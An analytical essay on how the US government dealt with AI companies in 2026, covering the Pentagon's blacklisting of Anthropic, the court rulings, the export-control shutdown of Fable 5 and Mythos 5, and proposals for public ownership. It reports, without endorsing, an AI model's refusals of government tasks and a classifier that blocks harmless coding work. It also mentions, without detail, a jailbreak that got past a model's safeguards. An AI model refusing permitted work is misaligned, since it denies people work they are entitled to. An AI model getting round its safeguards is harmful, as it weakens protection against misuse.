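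He also attacks a bill that Anthropic proposed, which would let regulators block a model that risked causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. The threshold only determines when regulators could stop a release, and other laws on death and injury would still apply below it. But he is right that a company helped choose the level of danger at which the government could overrule it.

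Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. Three days later he reposted the column in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), explaining that the owners should get nothing. He called the matter a question of sovereignty and named the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation. He had examined that law more carefully in November 2025 and conceded that it might not permit outright nationalization unless Congress restored the seizure provisions it had let lapse. He hoped that Congress would do so or that the Supreme Court would abandon its ruling in the steel case.

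Taking the companies without payment would create another legal problem, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog at Reason (2026), argues that even a plan to take half of the companies' shares would violate the amendment.

Ackerman thinks only the state has power comparable to that of the people who own AI, and he wants socialists to use the president's growing authority over the economy. The objection about concentrated power applies to his proposal, because a later president could use the same authority and the same models for purposes he would hate.

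Ackerman wanted the government to take over the AI companies because they are powerful, but his 2025 plan also depended on them running out of money. Once they needed a rescue, the government could set its own terms, pay them almost nothing for their work, or put them into receivership. He admitted at the time that his proposal had little political support. A year later he wrote that he had drawn on several recent books about the power of technology billionaires, and that none of those books had proposed nationalization.

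## February to September 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what American officials do when an AI company refuses them something important. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and the company won one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts in July 2025. Eight months later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, one against the Pentagon and one for it.

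### Two refusals

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under a policy that allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it did not treat the limits as a danger at the time.

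In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. For example, American agencies can buy phone-location records from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles of individual people. Some of this might be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

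Michael did not want the Pentagon to have to ask a company for permission. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

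In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the lawful-use term in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

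### What the Defense Production Act could force

The Defense Production Act gives the president two main powers over private production. The priority power lets the government place orders that suppliers must accept, with some exceptions, and fill before their other orders. The allocation power lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, for instance by reserving part of a factory's output for defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

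These powers would be most useful if Anthropic had too little computing power to serve every customer and the Pentagon wanted to be served first. But the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to use it without the two limits. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could force Anthropic to remove the limits.

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence, so he could arguably replace Anthropic's conditions with his own. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could say that its two limits were regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could reply that Anthropic had already changed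 its terms for military customers, or it could rewrite the rules.

It also matters whether the government wants different terms or a different model. Judge Lin found that the limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. An order to drop those limits would let the Pentagon use the same model for more purposes. If Claude itself refused a task, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and an order to do that is much harder to describe as putting one customer ahead of another.

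An order to retrain Claude would also raise a free speech question. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which outside supporters of Anthropic filed in the California case, argues that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If a court agreed, Anthropic could argue that the government was making it express something it did not believe. The government could answer that it was regulating how military equipment worked.

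Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so no court had to decide who was right. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

### The announcements and the formal decision

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

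Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic could have done far more damage than the loss of a customer. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of its computing power, and both work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic would have struggled to run Claude for anyone. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban.

The formal determination of March 3 was narrower. It excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove it. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's claim two days earlier that Anthropic was hostile and an unacceptable threat.

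### Two laws with different wording

A supply-chain-risk designation bars a supplier's products from specified government work. The Pentagon issued two against Anthropic, under separate laws, and the company challenged each in a different court on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
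| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or command | A wider range of information technology that the government buys |
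| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27 | Designation upheld, September 25 |

Both laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The most important difference was in their definitions. One uses "adversary" and "subvert", which both suggest hostility, while the other uses "any person", which does not, and "manipulate", which can be neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft.

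### Judge Lin's ruling

The government justified the California designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not access it or see what military users asked it. Anthropic also said it could change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon would test before use. The government offered no evidence against this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press.

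Judge Lin rejected that argument on August 27. She ruled that section 3252 covers covert attacks on government systems, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The Pentagon had also ignored its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work, but did not discuss any. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but could not use a sabotage law to punish a company it found difficult.

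### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao.

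Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. He held that a supplier's motives do not matter under section 4713, and wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

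This reasoning avoids the fact that had helped Anthropic most in California, that it could not alter an installed model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought training alone could limit what the military was able to do. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model and that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic would train that newer model. The Pentagon's own tests would catch some unwanted refusals before a model went into service, but perhaps not one that appeared only in rare battlefield conditions.

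The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks for government users. Judge Lin discussed one of these cases, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail soldiers.

The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority held that this made no difference to the outcome. It also accepted Hegseth's decision to make what it called a "clean break" rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

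### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The two courts' readings of the supply-chain laws can both be right because the laws differ. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. When Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected the contract term. Katsas concluded that Hegseth's angry post was mainly about that refusal.

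His account explains the timing well, but Judge Lin's better explains why the government went so far. A failed negotiation is a good reason to end a contract, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons that other contractors build. It does not explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. The government may have begun with a real contract dispute and then decided to make an example of the company.

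### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented and would have struck the designation down. At the hearing she had called it a "spectacular overreach". She noted that "manipulate" appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the defence secretary make a contractor choose between accepting his demands and being officially labelled a threat to national security.

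Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the ruling could also apply to companies with no views about warfare. A software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could "deny" the government its product, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Henderson's reading avoids these results. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words pointed to different threats.

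On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

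The California ruling also remained in force. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review after the September decision reported no further action in that case. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon work, while other agencies could still use its models.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The case for the government starts with the fact that voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, but did not choose Amodei. A commander who depends on dozens of suppliers cannot follow a different set of rules for each one, or phone a company during an attack. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". A think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case, pointing to Anthropic's own warnings about the threats that frontier models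 pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company that describes its product this way can hardly expect the government to treat it as an ordinary supplier.

Amodei said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not Anthropic, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Companies often decline contracts, and they usually lose only the revenue. Anthropic's supporters object to the further penalty. They include former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, also backed a rehearing. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he and other supporters argued that Anthropic's position helps the United States stay ahead in AI.

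Both principles can hold at once. If elected officials decide how the military uses AI, the Pentagon can refuse to buy a restricted Claude. It can also reasonably keep Claude out of the weapons its contractors build, because Claude might refuse a task and surprise a commander who didn't know the weapon used it. But neither of these powers justifies telling contractors which software to use in business unrelated to their Pentagon work. Democratic control also includes Congress, which could pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon would have to obey whichever supplier it used.

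### A supplier the Pentagon could replace

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none had raised Anthropic's concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the lawful-use term for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. Its contract dealt with them largely by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same if either changed. OpenAI also kept control of its own technical safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court.

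Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was a tiny part of its sales. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that, after the company's exclusion, investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Anthropic had told the court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Those losses could well have happened if Judge Lin had not temporarily blocked the wider measures in March, so the company's growth does not show that a government ban is harmless.

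A company that earned most of its money from the Pentagon and its contractors would probably have signed. Threatening to exclude such a company works almost as well as having the power to compel it, and the September ruling makes that threat more believable. Anthropic kept its two limits and most of its business but lost the Pentagon as a customer. By the definition used here, the designation gave the government no control over Anthropic, because the company still decided what to build and on what terms to sell it. The Pentagon resented a private veto, as expected from the argument about companies' power, but it responded by excluding the company.

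The government could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers, but it still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, less than two months after Trump's post, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Anthropic offered Mythos willingly, so officials did not need to force the company to provide it. If Anthropic had refused and no other company had a comparable model, excluding it would have been pointless, and the government would have had to do without the model or find out whether the Defense Production Act could compel Anthropic to provide it.

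## April to July 2026: Washington delays and withdraws AI models

Claude Mythos Preview brought White House officials back to Anthropic in April 2026 and changed how they dealt with the rest of the industry. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, the company gave it to selected government and technology partners so they could repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers found them, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

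Anthropic had turned down revenue because its product was dangerous, which made the danger easier to believe. It had also decided which organisations could improve their defences first. Federal law did not require a less cautious company to hold back an equally capable model.

The government began to respond within weeks. Anthropic's June 30 post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with officials on a new executive order, which puts the start around April 21. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House cyber office and national security agencies took part. Until then the Trump administration had mostly removed restrictions on AI. In May 2025, for example, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on AI exports because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic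 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the new order a marked change from this largely hands-off approach. The timing and the order's focus on hacking suggest, but do not prove, that Mythos Preview caused much of the change.

President Trump nearly abandoned the order, calling off a signing on May 21 because he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days and that the final version allowed 30.

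### The executive order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

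- ask whether a model under development was a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose those partners.

This would give officials a say in the kind of choice Anthropic had made in April. The 30 days were a maximum and ran before the release to partners, so the order set no waiting period for a public launch. It also set no penalty for a company that declined to take part.

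Trump ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later section left every department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive work. The government had helped test Fable 5 before the release, and a person close to Anthropic claimed in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had approved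 the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials spent about 24 hours dealing with the problem, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which is based on Reuters' reporting. Amodei told the officials the problem was limited and specific.

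Accounts of the last hours differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that he refused. The 90-minute deadline appears in press reports but not in Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30.

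Lutnick's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours Anthropic had turned off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

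Anthropic objected that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain why he thought the restrictions were necessary.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 American companies and institutions were to regain access, according to Fatimah (2026), *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because officials could check a short list of users. The Commerce Department lifted the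 controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic kept negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick restricted use by foreigners, so an American in Ohio could lawfully have gone on using Fable 5. She lost it for the following reasons:

1. Lutnick's order treated giving a foreign person access to either model as an export, which needed a licence.
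2. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe explains that this is why nationality mattered.
3. A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The category included some of Anthropic's own employees.
4. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign. People register for such services with an email address, without stating their nationality, and can easily disguise where they are, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out.
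5. The order took effect at once, which left no time to build a system of checks or obtain licences. Anthropic could be sure of obeying only by turning the models off for all users.

Even a passport check at registration would have missed many foreign users. Suppose a Chicago law firm uses an American company's research software, which sends questions to Fable 5. Anthropic's customer is the software company, but the person typing may be a Canadian lawyer on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the rule could cover this kind of indirect use.

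Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". R Street said the order did not prevent an American from passing Fable 5's answers to a foreigner. A foreign intelligence service could have obtained them through one cooperative American, while millions of ordinary users could not lawfully keep using the product.

### Whether using a model is an export

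The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company of a new licence requirement and takes effect without public comment. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

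Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal basis is plausible. The law most clearly covers the model weights, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees. To cut off customers, the Commerce Department had to treat remote use as an export too.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it doubtful that letting foreigners use the model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover. The House apparently shared that view, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology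 under export law.

The Commerce Department could reply that access eventually gives the technology away. A competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein mentions another possible theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help someone develop a cyberweapon. That theory would suit an order about particular kinds of answer better than one about whole models.

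The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. He also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law that grants the power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

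A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the export controls on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted them a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. If a court did rule that Congress had not authorised officials to withdraw a model through export controls, they could no longer claim that authority to withdraw another.

### What Anthropic gave in return

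In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. It promised to:

- let officials test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release
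- notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response
- set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide a significant amount of computing for government testing and research
- work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for frontier models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. But it interrupted harmless coding work more often, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

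Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it may have conceded less than it appears from the list. Even so, the government gained more power to see what the company was building, and a modest claim on its staff and computers. Lutnick also kept the power to stop its models by reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Neither side published the exact terms of the commitments.

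### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed its next model without a formal order. On June 26, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return in part, the company announced GPT-5.6 but held back the public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company had shown officials the model's capabilities in advance and, at their request, was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

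Other accounts suggest that officials approved the organisations given access, rather than only receiving a list of them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from DeepLearning.AI, puts the group at around 20 organisations and describes them as government-approved. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

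These events cast doubt on the promise that review would be voluntary. Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission, officials can refuse it, and selling without it is illegal. Anthropic's two models were subject to all three conditions from June 12 to June 30, at least for foreign customers. GPT-5.6 was not, since OpenAI had received only a request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework coercive in practice, which seems right for the companies with the strongest models.

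In one way the companies were worse off than under licensing, because a licence normally assures a company that it may sell its product. If Reuters' source was right, officials approved Fable 5 and then forced it off the market three days after its launch. But OpenAI's wider release came within weeks, and two companies' experience in one summer is little evidence that the arrangement is permanent.

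### Caution, hostility or improvisation

Defenders of the June 12 order argue that waiting was too risky. An export lawyer in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because officials can prevent harm first and settle the technical argument later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so a serious failure of the safeguards could have given the public Mythos 5's abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, sided with the administration and called the models' potential reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning."

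Later evidence weakens this defence. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

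Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named the same centre when Congress asked who in the department assessed such risks. If Anthropic reported the centre's view accurately, the department's experts gave little support to the claim that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Pausing the model for a day or two to compare it with others would have been much easier to justify than taking it offline for 18 days.

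Critics also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to do so. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. The delay of GPT-5.6 counts against this explanation, because it shows that officials worried about OpenAI's model too. Amazon's role in raising the alarm also counts against it, since Amazon had invested in Anthropic. But officials approached OpenAI with a request before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas they sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Hostility may have made the action against Anthropic harsher, even if it did not prompt it.

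More of the details fit the explanation that officials were sincerely frightened and improvised because they had no plan. When Amazon's warning arrived, agencies still had seven weeks to finish the tests that Trump had ordered on June 2. They had no agreed measure of danger and no procedure for withdrawing a model, so they used an export rule that did not fit the case. Just Security observes that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders. An August Senate letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), accepted that officials may have had real security concerns but warned that opaque and ad hoc decisions could do broader harm.

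### Who could block a release

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a model. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for a power to "block or deter deployment" of frontier models that posed unacceptable risks, based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. After the shutdown, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

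Other proposals would give different officials different powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. The table compares these proposals with what the government did in June.

| Arrangement | Who would decide | What they could do | Status |
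|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The director of the National Security Agency | Designate a model as covered, but not block it | Voluntary |
| Lutnick's June 12 letter | The Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreigners' use, which in practice stopped all use | Binding until June 30 |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department | Control foreigners' remote use of listed technology | Passed by the House in January |
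| Anthropic's proposal | The government, after outside assessment | Block deployment of models with unacceptable risks | Needs a new law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA | Make companies install ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Bill in the House |

The Remote Access Security Act would remove the main legal doubt about the June order, which could make a similar shutdown easier to defend in court, but it would not require better evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses systems that misbehave once they are running and does not create a way to judge a model before release. Anthropic's proposal would create one, but a law based on it would have to specify who chooses the assessors and what level of danger is too high.

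Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first two. The scale would give officials something firmer to rely on than a company's assurances, but it would be more credible if the companies were not its only authors. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also warns of regulatory capture, in which a review process ends up letting only a few companies' models through.

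Outside assessment also takes time, and in June officials believed they had only hours. A law could deal with this by letting the government suspend a model for a few days, then requiring it to show a judge its evidence or restore access. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

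## June to December 2026: job losses and proposals for public ownership

In June 2026, while the Commerce Department was keeping two of Anthropic's models off the market, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the public shares in AI companies. Sanders warned about job losses and the wealth of a few owners, and Trump talked about making the public rich.

Voters who lose work to AI, or expect to, can press politicians for taxes on AI companies, limits on automation, benefits for people who lose their jobs, or public ownership. Most of these policies would give the government little control over AI companies. A law that stopped a bank from replacing its clerks with software would restrict the bank, and its only effect on the AI company would be a lost sale. Benefits need not involve AI companies at all. Heavy job losses could therefore change tax and welfare policy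 substantially without leading the government to take control of any AI company.

### What the employment figures show

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to track employment in jobs where AI can do much of the work. In August 2026 they published an update to their "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study, with a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found, however, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier they had reported a relative decline of 13 percent.

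Some of these young people will have found other jobs, so the 19 percent gap does not measure how many are out of work. AI may also explain only part of the gap, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The economists did try to allow for changes that affected whole firms.

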